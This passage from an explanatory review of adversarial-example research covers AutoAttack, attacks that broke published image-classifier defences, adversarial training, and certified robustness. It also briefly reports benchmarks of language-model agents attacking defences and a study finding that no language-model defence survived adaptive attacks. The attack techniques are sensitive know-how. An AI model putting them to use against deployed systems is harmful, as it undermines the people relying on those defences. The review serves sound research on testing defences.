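Such aids do not replace judgement. Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their 2019 checklist of common testing mistakes are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, fails to satisfy them all.

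### AutoAttack

Even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines were evaluating their defences incorrectly, so Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that needed no judgement. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

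- The first attack is projected gradient descent with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the program halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best picture so far.
- The second is the same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
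- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, again towards nine classes.
- The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack. It changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

The different loss in the second attack deals with the problem that made defensive distillation look strong. In its basic form, it is

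DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class has a score of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, the loss is −200/500, which is still −0.4. Inflating the scores therefore no longer hides the slope. The loss becomes positive as soon as another class overtakes the correct one.

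Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but many researchers came to treat it as the gold standard.

### How dummy classes fooled AutoAttack

AutoAttack searches for a picture in which some other class outscores the correct one. In 2024, Yanyun Wang and colleagues published a defence in which that can happen while the final answer stays correct. Their network has two outputs for every class, a real one and a "dummy" one. They train it to label an ordinary picture of a cat "cat" and an altered one "dummy cat". In use, the defence reports both as "cat".

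Suppose a picture's scores are 6 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog". An attack that tries to push "cat" below at least one other class might change them to 4, 7 and 3.5. This achieves the attack's goal, but the defence still answers "cat". Another change could produce 5, 4.5 and 5.5, which would make the answer "dog". The attack is unlikely to find that change, because training has made "dummy cat" the easiest class to raise above "cat".

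Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, attack both outputs at once. Their loss is

α · L(cat) + (1 − α) · L(dummy cat)

where L(cat) is high when the score for "cat" is low compared with the others, and L(dummy cat) works the same way. The weight α depends on which of the two is ahead:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_cat − z_dummy cat)))

With c set to 2, about the best value against the main defence, α is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.88 when "cat" leads by 1. The attack therefore works mainly on whichever output is ahead, without letting the other recover. A very large c makes α jump between 0 and 1, which did worse in tests.

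On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the main dummy-class defence had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack. The DAWA attack reduced this to 32.01% with 100 steps and to 29.52% with 1,000. It needed only three steps to push accuracy below AutoAttack's result, which takes 4,900 steps. DAWA also reduced the robust accuracy of two variants of the defence, from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

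The dummy classes may even have made the network easier to fool. In tests by Jung and Szyller, the same type of network with ordinary adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 49.43% at that budget. But they used a 20-step attack, and a stronger one would lower the figure somewhat.

AutoAttack failed here because it uses a fixed criterion for success, and the defence changed what counts as success. Running it longer would not have helped much. The same limit applies to DAWA, which someone had to design after reading how this defence works.

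### A defence undone by one line of code

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), one of the most prestigious computer security conferences, accepted Sabre, a defence by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras that filters and reconstructs a picture before classification. Two weeks before the conference, Carlini (2024) explained in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* why the reported results could not be right.

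The Sabre paper gave an accuracy of more than 60% on handwritten digits when the attacker could change every pixel by half the brightness range. That is impossible, as Verma and Swami's figure was, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square. The paper also reported an accuracy of 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. Sabre's inventors replied that the defence had improved its accuracy by removing noise from the pictures. Carlini pointed out that, if so, leaving the pictures alone would be a stronger attack than the ones in the paper.

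In a companion paper, Carlini (2024) traced the false result to a bug in the test. The test applied BPDA, which replaces a useless gradient with that of a smoother function, to Sabre's transformation of the image, where the attack did not need it. Carlini edited one line so that the gradient passed through the transformation, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

The inventors answered that their released code was incomplete, and they published a new version with a rounding step that the paper had not described. BPDA is useful for steps like rounding, but this time the test did not include it. Carlini added BPDA, again by changing one line, and accuracy fell below the baseline. The inventors said they had omitted the new component from the paper for lack of space and because it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini replied that the defence either needs the component, in which case the paper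 should have described it, or fails without it.

The defence's inventors then said that a further correction was coming. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks and asked the conference's programme chairs for help, without result. He published the findings on 6 May 2024. At the end of that month the inventors released a third version, which changed about 300 lines of code. Carlini disabled one line during the attack, and accuracy fell back to 0%.

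This account of the correspondence comes from Carlini, and the inventors might tell it differently. But the edits to the code and the figure with the impossible accuracy are public. Sabre was also not the first such case at this conference. A paper at the 2023 meeting reported that attacks with a budget of 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time on pictures whose values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 1 is already enough for the attacker to replace any picture with any other.

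### An attack that broke its own rules

In the same year, Carlini co-wrote an attack that had a serious bug of its own. It targeted a defence that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan had proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their network takes as input several copies of a picture at different resolutions, each with random noise added. Classifiers attached to several of its layers each score the classes, and a final step called CrossMax combines the scores so that no single layer dominates the result.

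When an attacker starts from a plain grey picture and follows the defended network's gradient towards a class, the result contains features that people recognise as belonging to that class, whereas ordinary networks produce something like noise. This was an unusual argument for the defence, because it suggested that the network relied on features that people use too and that its gradients were sound.

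Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that the gradients were still badly masked. A plot of the loss around a picture was full of spikes, caused largely by the random noise. They also planted adversarial examples as described above, and the original test found them only 60% of the time. They argue that many robust models have gradients that people can interpret, but that a model can have such gradients without being robust.

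On CIFAR-10, the network had a clean accuracy of 88.9% and a robust accuracy of 61.8% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues lowered the robust accuracy in stages, using only known techniques. Running projected gradient descent for 500 steps reduced it to 54.0%. They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, attacked that easier network, and used the resulting images against the original, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the random noise reduced it to 27.5%, and some extra steps against the full defence reduced it to 19.8%. Restarting these last steps several times reduced it to 3.5%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the whole attack reduced robust accuracy from 47.9% to 0.3%.

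The last result was wrong. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of every change, got different results, and then examined the attackers' program. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), he explains that the program limited each round of the attack to 8/255, but measured this from the picture the previous round had produced instead of from the original. The total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after the full 20. At 128/255 an attacker can already turn any picture plain grey, so an accuracy near zero at that size is no evidence for or against the defence.

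Jie Zhang confirmed the error by email in December 2024. Two days later another co-author, Florian Tramèr, publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake". The team then corrected the attack and amended the paper, now titled *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The corrected attack stays within the proper budget and still reduces robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

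Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own attack, using a stronger network that combines all 54 layers. The two sides tested different networks, so their figures do not contradict each other. Both figures are well below the 48% first reported for CIFAR-100 and well above the near-zero accuracy in the first version of the attack.

Fort adds that some successful attacks on his network change what people see. At a lecture, he showed an altered picture of a house that the network had labelled "road" and one of the sea that it had labelled "mountain". Asked to choose from a short list of answers, most of the audience agreed with the network. A picture that also misleads people is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, so counting it as one would understate the defence's robustness. But two pictures and a restricted choice of answers cannot show how often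 attacks change what people see.

A few lines of code measuring the distance between each adversarial image and its original would have exposed the bug. This is a reason to check reported breaks as carefully as reported defences, even when the attackers are among the most experienced in the field.

### Who repeats the tests?

Fort had a strong reason to check the attack because the defence was his own. Usually nobody has such a reason. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, note that researchers do not consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so they tend to wait until they can report eight or more breaks in one paper.

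The work is also tedious. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 papers that proposed a defence and came with code, and after a few hours on each they could run the code from only 46. Most of the others depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. In the re-evaluation of the 2018 conference defences, rebuilding the defences took five times longer than attacking them.

Reviewers have even less time and seldom run the code. They would struggle to find a bug like Sabre's from the paper alone, but they could have seen the impossible accuracy in one of its figures. Carlini blames a lack of awareness. Reviewers would call in an expert to check a claimed proof of a famous conjecture, but they often do not realise how unlikely a new defence is to work.

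Language-model agents might take over some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well they do it. An agent receives a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of the pictures. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on unaltered ones. The benchmark has 51 real implementations from the 46 papers, plus 24 defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

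In the version published at a machine-learning conference in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that several agents together broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, broke almost as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences. Success on tidy exercises is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can break defences in a researcher's actual code.

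An earlier round of tests shows where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked through each real defence in four stages, and the number of defences it could still handle fell at each one:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture and get scores | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a single-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

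The agent failed on 20 defences before starting the attack itself, mostly because it could not convert their complicated processing of the input into a usable form. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have. When an agent obtained a gradient that the defence had masked, it never found the right remedy. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

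These results come from models that are now more than a year old, and agents have since done better on a related task. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents discovered attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods. If agents become equally good at attacking image defences, inventors and reviewers could use them to test a defence with little effort before publication. A successful attack would disprove the robustness claim, provided someone checks that it stayed within the perturbation budget. An agent's failure to find one would be no better evidence of robustness than anyone else's.

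Defences for language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined twelve and found that none withstood strong adaptive attacks.

### What an average leaves out

Even a correctly measured robust accuracy is an average over ordinary test pictures. Jung and Szyller proposed an audit that looks for a network's weakest points instead. It uses "canaries", which are training pictures with deliberately wrong labels. The auditor does the following:

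1. Train a reference network and use it to find the training pictures that seem easiest to push into another class.
2. Replace each one's label with the wrong class that the reference network considers most likely. A cat might become a "dog".
3. Train the defended network on the full set of pictures, including the mislabelled ones.
4. Keep only the canaries that the network has learned, meaning those it now labels as the auditor taught it.
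5. Attack each of these within the budget, trying to make the network return to the true label.

Jung and Szyller applied this to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using 500 of the training pictures (1%) as canaries. The network learned 337 of them (67.40%), and at a budget of 8/255 the attack restored the true label for 307 of those (91.10%). An ordinary attack on the same network succeeded on only 36.82% of the test pictures that the network had classified correctly.

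The lower of the two rates estimates how often an attacker can turn a right answer into a wrong one on a typical picture. The higher one comes from pictures that the auditor chose for their weakness and then mislabelled, where the attack turns a wrong answer into the right one. That change is probably easier to cause, because everything else the network has learned about cats supports the true label. So an attacker will not succeed nine times out of ten against this network in use, and its robust accuracy on the test set was still 51.31%.

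A comparison within the study suggests how much the choice of pictures matters. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the attack restored the true label for 64.29% of the learned canaries, while ordinary attacks succeeded 38.65% of the time. When Jung and Szyller picked both the pictures and the wrong labels at random, the attack still restored 52.27%. About half of the gap between this attack and ordinary ones therefore remained without any search for weak points. However, the network had learned fewer than a fifth of the random canaries, so the 52.27% figure is based on only 88 pictures.

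In the first network, the attack restored the true labels of 61.13% of the learned canaries with changes limited to half the usual maximum size, while most ordinary pictures withstood changes up to the full limit. Jung and Szyller also audited two defences that provide robustness certificates. The certificates covered much smaller changes for canaries than for ordinary pictures, but no attack restored a canary's true label within its certified range.

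## How much protection does adversarial training give?

Most of the defences described so far add a component to a network, and attackers find a way around it. Adversarial training instead changes only the network's parameters, by training it on adversarial examples generated afresh throughout training. The robustness that Mądry and colleagues claimed for it in 2017 has roughly held, but the protection is partial. Even on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained networks still misclassify about a quarter of images under attack.

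### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for parameters, θ, that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training replaces each picture's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

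Here E is the average over pictures x and their labels y, drawn from the data D. The "max" is the attacker's task, as before, and the "min" is the defender's task of finding parameters that keep the loss low even after the attacker has maximised it.

The training program approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the loop runs as follows:

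1. Take a batch of one or two thousand labelled pictures.
2. Hold the parameters fixed. Add a random change within the budget of 8/255 to every picture, then take ten steps of 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, staying within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels.
4. Compute the slopes for the parameters and adjust them to reduce that loss.
5. Discard the altered pictures and start again with the next batch.

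The altered pictures have to be fresh because step 4 changes the network. A perturbation that fooled the network before may no longer fool it, while a new one may. If the collection of altered pictures were fixed, the network could learn to handle those and remain just as easy to fool with others.

Many later versions of adversarial training use TRADES, whose loss combines the network's errors on the unaltered picture with a measure of how much an attack can change its answer. Developers choose how much to favour robustness by setting β, the weight of the second part.

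### Why this defence survived

An adversarially trained network has no extra component that hides its gradients, so standard attacks usually work on it as intended. Its developers also run a strong attack on it millions of times during training. Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 45.8% in 2017, and RobustBench lists their network at 44.04% under the stronger attacks in AutoAttack. Four other defences near the bottom of the RobustBench ranking have clean accuracies of 89 to 94% and robust accuracies of 1.35% or less.

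Adversarial training can itself lead to gradient masking. A network can reduce its loss in step 4 either by becoming harder to fool or by making the search in step 2 fail, and the latter probably happened with Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all network. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review and testing tool by an independent researcher, cites work showing that TRADES can also mask gradients under certain choices of β, batch size and learning rate. An adversarially trained network therefore needs the same careful testing as any other.

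### From 44% to 74% in six years

Progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was fast and then slowed. The best robust accuracy in the RobustBench ranking rose from Mądry and colleagues' 44.04% to 65.87% by October 2020. Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. The 2024 network was still first in April 2026. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, but an attacker can turn about one in five of its correct answers into wrong ones.

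Much of the improvement came from more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers began generating more with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Zekai Wang and colleagues used 50 million synthetic pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one network design on different mixtures of real and synthetic pictures and attacked each version with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. With real pictures only, robust accuracy was 56.85% and clean accuracy was 77.16%. When nine in ten pictures were synthetic, robust accuracy rose to 73.77% and clean accuracy to 94.40%.

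*VanillaBench* noted in July 2026 that the newest model in the RobustBench ranking dates from 2024, so it misses later work. Wu and colleagues' largest network has a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 95.76%, both higher than the top-ranked model's. It is a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and learns how they relate, whereas the leading models in the ranking are mostly convolutional networks.

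Other recent gains come from components added to a network after adversarial training, and these deserve more suspicion. One component, MeanSparse, raised the AutoAttack result of Bartoldson and colleagues' network to 75.28%. An attack using BPDA, which gets past steps with useless gradients, then reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the result without MeanSparse. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the same network's final layer and reports that robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. He acknowledges that the new layer obfuscates gradients and designed an attack to get around this, but nobody else appears to have tried to break the defence yet.

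For ImageNet's much larger photographs, researchers usually halve the budget to 4/255. The top RobustBench entry listed by *VanillaBench* has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%, though it also uses MeanSparse, and its robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack alone. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a robust accuracy of 71.0% for AdvXL, a network with a billion parameters trained on more than a billion captioned web pictures.

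Training AdvXL was feasible only because its developers used small images and a weak attack for most of it. The network trained first on 5.12 billion images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with a two-step attack, and then on about 45 million larger images, with a three-step attack. This took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best ImageNet model. The developers estimate that using full-sized images and the three-step attack throughout would have taken 20 times more again.

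### Would more computing power solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach can go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. Then they fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it has the form

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

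where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Making the network larger shrinks the first term and adding pictures shrinks the second. E stays however large both become, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

According to the formula, earlier record-holding networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million parameters beat Zekai Wang and colleagues' 267-million-parameter network by about one percentage point, using the same amount of computation for training.

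Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting near the 90% ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. That is hundreds of millions of times more computation than their own record took. The estimate could easily be wrong because it extrapolates so far, and it assumes the same kind of network and training method. Better methods could change the amount of computation needed, so the researchers recommend looking for those instead of just building larger networks.

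To find out why accuracy under attack would have a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked pictures, and the people then labelled the originals. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. If they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

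The researchers classed 727 of the attacked pictures as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. A picture counted as valid if two of the four labellers identified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Some of the invalid pictures had become ambiguous. In 39% of the 727, most labellers made the same mistake as the network because the attack had made the picture look like the wrong class.

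This is a problem for the benchmark, because attacks on this network at 8/255 change about 7% of the test images so much that the original label no longer fits. Robustness itself seems to cause the problem, because an attack on a robust network has to change more of what people look at than an attack on an undefended one, which can exploit patterns that people do not notice. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite also found that images made to fool robust networks fool people more easily.

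Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, leaving a gap of about 17 percentage points. The human figures are rough because all three people belonged to the research team. The attacks also targeted the network, so the study does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them.

### What the protection costs

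The ten attack steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Estimates for the whole process vary with the method, and Wang and colleagues, who built AdvXL, cite a range of 3 to 30 times the usual amount. The trained network runs as fast as any other of the same design.

The loss of clean accuracy is permanent, but it tends to be hard to see in research papers, which usually compare a new robust network with older robust ones. That comparison doesn't show a company how many more mistakes the new network will make on ordinary pictures than an undefended one would. *VanillaBench* compares 186 networks in RobustBench with undefended networks. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier it lists is 99.50% accurate, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network makes more than twelve times as many errors on unaltered pictures.

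That comparison is somewhat unfair because the best undefended classifiers also have better designs, so the table includes the average gap between each robust network and an undefended one of the same or a similar design.

| Test | Average clean accuracy of robust networks | Gap to the best undefended network | Gap to a similar undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.01 points | 7.59 points |
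| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.71 points | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.47 points | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.88 points | 8.52 points |

The averages include many old networks. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the accuracy gap to the best undefended network is 5.85 points. The matching is also imperfect. *VanillaBench* had to use a related design for about half of the networks, because some designs have no published accuracy for their undefended version. For CIFAR-100, the gap shrinks to 13.96 points when only exact matches are counted. Even so, the accuracy loss is clearly larger when there are more classes to tell apart.

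Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Bartoldson and colleagues' network makes about 5.8 more mistakes than the best undefended network per hundred ordinary pictures. It makes about 74 fewer per hundred pictures attacked at 8/255, since such attacks would presumably fool the undefended network every time. If all mistakes are equally harmful, their network is the better choice only when more than about 7% of the pictures are attacks. In a security product, it may be worth using even if attacks are much rarer, because a mistake that an attacker chooses can do far more damage than a random one.

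### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off is inherent. A simplified version of their argument shows why it might be. Suppose a picture has one strong feature, such as the overall shape of an animal, that gives the right class 90% of the time, and thousands of faint features, each barely informative, that together give it 99% of the time. An attacker who can make only small changes to the picture can reverse all the faint features but not the strong one. A network that uses the faint features gets 99% of ordinary pictures right but almost none under attack, while one that ignores them gets 90% right in both cases. No training method can achieve both 99% accuracy and robustness in this example, because the extra nine points come from features that the attacker controls.

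Wang's work on replacing the final layer similarly suggests that a classifier that responds strongly to small differences can separate similar classes, but also responds strongly to an attacker's changes.

These arguments show that a trade-off can exist, but not that today's networks have reached its limit. *Robust Alignment*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), suggests that some accuracy is lost without making networks more robust. They picked out the training pictures that an attack could flip with less than a tenth of the usual budget. Training with much weaker attacks on these pictures improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, while weakening the attacks on the other pictures badly reduced robustness. They argue that full-strength attacks on borderline pictures complicate the decision boundary without teaching the network anything useful. Yanyun Wang, the lead researcher,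 was also behind the dummy-class defence that later lost half of its reported robust accuracy, so an independent test of the resulting method would be welcome.

In other experiments, clean and robust accuracy also rose together. *S2O* (2026), which adds statistics about the network's weights to adversarial training, reports gains in both for two vision transformers. On Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by 2.2% for one and 3.4% for the other. Wu and colleagues lowered β from 6 to 2, which raised clean accuracy from 93.07% to 95.21% and robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.22%.

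Clean and robust accuracy have risen together in the RobustBench ranking since 2018, which supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues' best network has a higher clean accuracy than the undefended network at the bottom of the ranking (95.76% against 94.78%), but it learned from 50 million synthetic pictures that the undefended network did not have. In *VanillaBench*'s comparisons, the few robust networks that beat a similar undefended one did so by no more than 0.40 percentage points. Current methods evidently lose more accuracy than they need to, but nobody has yet shown that a better method could avoid the loss entirely.

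### Outside the trained budget

Adversarial training makes a network better at withstanding the kinds of attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images whose pixels had been altered by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, and its accuracy dropped sharply when attackers went slightly beyond that limit.

Changing the norm has a similar effect. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker limited by it can still make a few large ones. The usual ℓ1 budget for ImageNet is 75, which is enough to turn 25 of an image's roughly 50,000 pixels from black to white. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would not allow this. Wang and colleagues compared networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, and the table shows the networks' robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

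| Network | ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | ℓ2, budget 2 | ℓ1, budget 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL (largest version) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Some protection carries over to other types of attack, and AdvXL lost almost none of its robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. But under ℓ1 attacks, Swin-B lost more than half of its robust accuracy, and even AdvXL lost a third. A buyer who saw only the first column would not know about these losses.

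Developers can train a network against several norms at once, but this lowers clean accuracy further. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tested two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The network trained only against ℓ1 attacks classified 87.06% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 81.74% for the network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Different teams trained them three years apart, so the extra norms may not explain the whole gap.

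Average robustness over several types of change is misleading, because an attacker can choose whichever type works best. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks. He also cites MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the networks did worse than random guessing. This test is harsh, and its result depends on how strong the strongest attacks were.

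Some alterations do not fit any of these norms. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that fine-tuning on adversarial examples helped one network design cope with changes in structure but not in colour. And an attacker who does not need to start from a real photograph faces no limit on how far the image can be altered. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a particular class. They examined 18 networks of varying robustness and concluded that even the most robust confidently classify vastly more images as, for example, a cat than a person would.

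## What does a mathematical proof of robustness guarantee?

A robustness certificate covers changes that no attack has found, while robust accuracy measured with attacks does not. Randomized smoothing obtains certificates by building a new classifier, which returns the class that an existing one predicts most often across many noisy copies of a picture. Bound propagation leaves the network as it is and calculates how far an attacker could move its scores.

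### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier and add Gaussian noise to its input. The noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the ordinary one gives most often over all possible noisy copies of the picture. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this class. If p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

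R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve. For example, 99% of the curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The proof assumes the worst network that could have produced these votes. If 99% of the noisy copies of a cat picture are classified as "cat", the other 1% could lie anywhere around the picture. The best arrangement for an attacker who moves the picture in one direction is to have them all behind a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. Only 1% of the noise reaches past this boundary, so it must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, away from the picture. Moving the picture 0.5 towards the boundary raises the share of copies beyond it to about 9%. The share reaches one half only when the picture reaches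 the boundary, after a move of 1.16. With any other arrangement, the attacker has to move the picture at least as far to change the majority.

A network with exactly this flat boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. The formula also requires no knowledge of the network's size or design, so in 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. But the ordinary classifier has to work on noisy pictures, so Cohen and his co-authors trained it on them.

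Random resizing, one of the broken 2018 defences, also relied on randomness, and attackers beat it by averaging over the random choices. Averaging cannot defeat a smoothing certificate, because the certificate already describes the average.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most frequent class, say "cat".
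2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many come back as "cat".
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p, chosen so that there is at most a 0.1% chance of it exceeding the true value. If 99,100 copies come back as "cat", the bound is about 0.99.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and report "cat" with the resulting radius. Otherwise, abstain.

A smoothing certificate is therefore a proof with a small chance of error. If 10,000 pictures are certified this way, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 are classified as "cat", the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9.

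Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Classifying an ImageNet image without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 of them. However, the program abstained on 12% of ordinary images when it used 100 copies, compared with 1% when it used 10,000.

### How far does the radius reach?

A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. Changing every one of them by 8/255, or eight brightness steps, gives a change of ℓ2 length about 12.2. A radius of 1.16 is less than a tenth of that. Within that radius, an attacker could change about 1,370 of the values by eight steps, which is fewer than one in a hundred.

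Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs at several radii, choosing the best noise level for each.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Proved accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate at the stated radius. Adding more noise makes larger radii possible, but it also obscures more of the image, so accuracy on clean images falls.

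### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Smoothing works because the share of votes for a class can change only gradually as the picture changes. Developers can build a similar limit into the network itself. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how. A network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest ℓ2 change in its list of scores that a change of length 1 in the picture can cause. If the winning class leads the next one by M, no change shorter than

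M / (L · √2)

can alter the answer. The √2 allows for the winning score falling while another rises. The program needs only one ordinary pass through the network to find M, so the certificate costs almost nothing once L is known.

L is at most the product of the layers' constants. For an ordinary network, this product is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is close to zero. Developers therefore restrict each layer's constant to 1. Brau and colleagues compare the two kinds of network on one CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network gave the winning class a lead of 10.2, but a change with an ℓ2 length of about 0.07 eliminated that lead. The restricted network had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

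Such networks used to perform poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them up to a billion parameters and reports improvements in proved accuracy over earlier work of 8% at a radius of 1 and 3% at a radius of 36/255. The method does not yet suit transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

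### An interval through two neurons

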